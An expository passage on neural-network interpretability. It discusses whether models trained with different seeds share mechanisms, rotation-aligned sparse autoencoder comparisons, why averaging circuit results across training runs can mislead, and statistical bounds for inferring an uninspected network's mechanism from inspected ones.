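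The conflicting scores reveal a difference in behaviour that the data didn't test, since the first model outputs "yes" and the second "no" when a is 1 and b is 0. As Thackshanaramana notes, SHAP depends only on a model's outputs and on how the features are distributed, so conflicting scores mean the outputs differ somewhere, if only in how confident the models are. Matching scores don't prove that two models compute their answers the same way, as the toy networks Q and R showed.

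### The case for shared mechanisms

Many interpretability researchers nevertheless expect different models trained on similar tasks to learn the same or similar features and circuits. Bali and colleagues trace this idea, called the universality hypothesis, to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and others and to later work by Bilal Chughtai and others. In its strong form, the same circuits appear in every model, while in a weaker form the general approach is the same but the details can vary.

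The hypothesis is plausible because models trained on the same data are exposed to the same regularities, and some ways of using them may be much easier to learn than others. The layer results in the GPT-2 table support the weaker form of the hypothesis, as does the earlier finding that attention heads' susceptibilities followed the same broad pattern in four networks with different seeds.

Models may also look more different than they are. Suppose one network represents sand as (1, 0) and the horizon as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second network's representations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, and if its later layers are adjusted for that rotation, the two networks behave identically. Yet a direct comparison of the numbers would show no resemblance.

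In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), independent researcher McCann argues that this accounts for most of the difference between seeds. He studied a toy bracket-matching model and nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m trained with different seeds.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one model's internal activity.
2. Apply it unchanged to a second model's activity on the same text.
3. Find the single rotation that brings the second model's activity as close as possible to the first's.
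4. Apply the autoencoder again after the rotation.

Without the rotation, the autoencoder usually did worse than always guessing the average activity. With it, the autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variance in the Pythia models, and nearly as much in the toy models as in the model it was trained on. The rotations looked random, which suggests that each run's coordinates are more or less arbitrary.

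This is good evidence that comparing coordinates directly can be badly misleading, but weaker evidence that the models share features. In the toy model, the autoencoder also rebuilt 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity. A rotation could therefore succeed largely by matching the overall shape of the activity, even if the individual features differed.

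McCann trained separate autoencoders on different models and compared their features without any rotation. At many points in the models, at least 98% of the features had close matches. He considers this statistic misleading, but a random rotation between the models should have destroyed such matches. Something must therefore be producing them, though it may not be anything the models learned.

More direct tests gave mixed results. Shared features should respond to the same pieces of text in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between their responses rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, a clear improvement but far from a match. In the toy models, McCann also aligned two networks as well as he could, then used the measured effect of switching off each component in one to predict the effect in the other. The predicted and actual effects had correlations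 between 0.52 and 0.69, so the predictions accounted for only about a quarter to a half of the variance.

The last test is the most relevant to explaining one network's answer. Two networks can hold the same information at some point, up to a rotation, even though different components put it there.

### When an average describes no model

If mechanisms differ between runs, averaging the results of internal experiments can be misleading. The earlier toy network Q computes relu(a) − relu(a − b), and R computes relu(b) − relu(b − a). Suppose half of all training runs produce Q and half produce R. As before, patching activity from input (1, 0) into each network on input (1, 1) shows how much of the information about b passes through each unit.

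| | Effect through the first unit | Effect through the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | −1 |
| R | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Averaged over the population, each unit carries half the information, but in every individual network a single unit carries all of it. A repair based on the average would therefore change the wrong unit as well as the right one. Training ten thousand networks would make the average of −0.5 more precise but would not fix this problem.

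Averaging the weights of Q and R is no better. The first unit becomes relu(a/2 + b/2) and the second is always 0, so the combined network outputs the average of a and b instead of the smaller one. On (1, 0) it gives 0.5, while Q and R both give 0.

In real models, heads that play the same role can also have different numbers. In the four GPT-2 models whose pair of heads lies in layers 8 and 10, the layer 10 head has a different number in each of them. Averaging the importance of each numbered head over the four models would make several heads in that layer look moderately important, although each model relies mainly on one.

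Averaging can also produce a list of important features that doesn't closely match any single model's list. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) reconstructed a published method for finding genes related to a disease and refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients. The usual report would list the 50 genes with the highest average importance. No single refit had more than 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. The mismatch isn't always so large. In a second experiment, with 10,000 logistic regressions, the averaged list shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the models. These experiments concern features and mostly involve much simpler models than neural networks, so they are only an analogy for circuits.

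The remedy is to examine each network separately before combining the results. An investigator could then correctly report that half the networks carry the information in the first unit and half in the second, and would know what to look for in the network that gave the answer.

### From inspected models to an uninspected one

Suppose a researcher has inspected n networks from the same procedure, and all of them recognise a boat by the horizon. Another network from that procedure is out of reach. If a share q of all such networks are exceptions, the chance of seeing none among n is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

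1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions.

| Networks inspected, all alike | 95% upper bound on exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Five networks can all agree even if nearly half of all networks are different. For example, all five GPT-2 models with a shared recipe needed two heads at the 90% threshold, but this alone can't rule out that 45% of such models need some other number.

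The upper bound is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. If every value of q was equally likely before the inspections, the chance that the next network is an exception is 1/(n + 2), which is about 14% after five networks and 3% after thirty.

When the inspected networks have different circuits, we can only estimate the probability that another network has a particular one. Of the 30 small recurrent networks, 19 had a circuit of three units, so the best guess for a thirty-first is also three units, with a probability of about 63% (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 80%).

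These figures hold only if the inspected networks and the uninspected one are independent draws from the same procedure. Models that started from the same pretrained weights may share a mechanism just because of those weights, so they can't represent models that started from different weights. The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same mechanism before inspecting the networks, and the inspections have to be reliable. If they missed a fifth of the exceptions, the bound for 30 networks would rise from just under 10% to about 12%.

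Selection is a more serious problem, because people usually ask for an explanation when an answer is odd. If only one training run in twenty produces a network that labels the cow "boat", that network is atypical, and the researcher should compare it only with others that make the same mistake. Finding 30 of those would take about 600 training runs.

Even then, the result is a guess about the uninspected network, and direct inspection can overturn it. If patching shows that this network relies on the sand, it doesn't matter that thirty others use the horizon. Direct inspection often takes less compute too, since the certificates for the larger language models needed at most about 45,000 trials on a finished model and no retraining. Inference from other models is mainly useful when nobody can access the weights.

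Where the weights are available, the other models can still shorten the search. A researcher studying a sixth GPT-2 model from the same recipe could start with the 144 pairs that have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, instead of all 10,296 possible pairs. A good starting order helps because the method of He and colleagues requires less evidence for sets proposed early. If the right pair comes first, its score has to reach 40, and if it comes tenth, 2,200. The score grows exponentially with the number of trials, so confirming the tenth pair takes only about twice as many trials as confirming the first. The first 144 pairs might all fail, since the heads can be in other layers, as in the model with seed 777, where they are in layers 8 and 9. The researcher would then have to widen the search.
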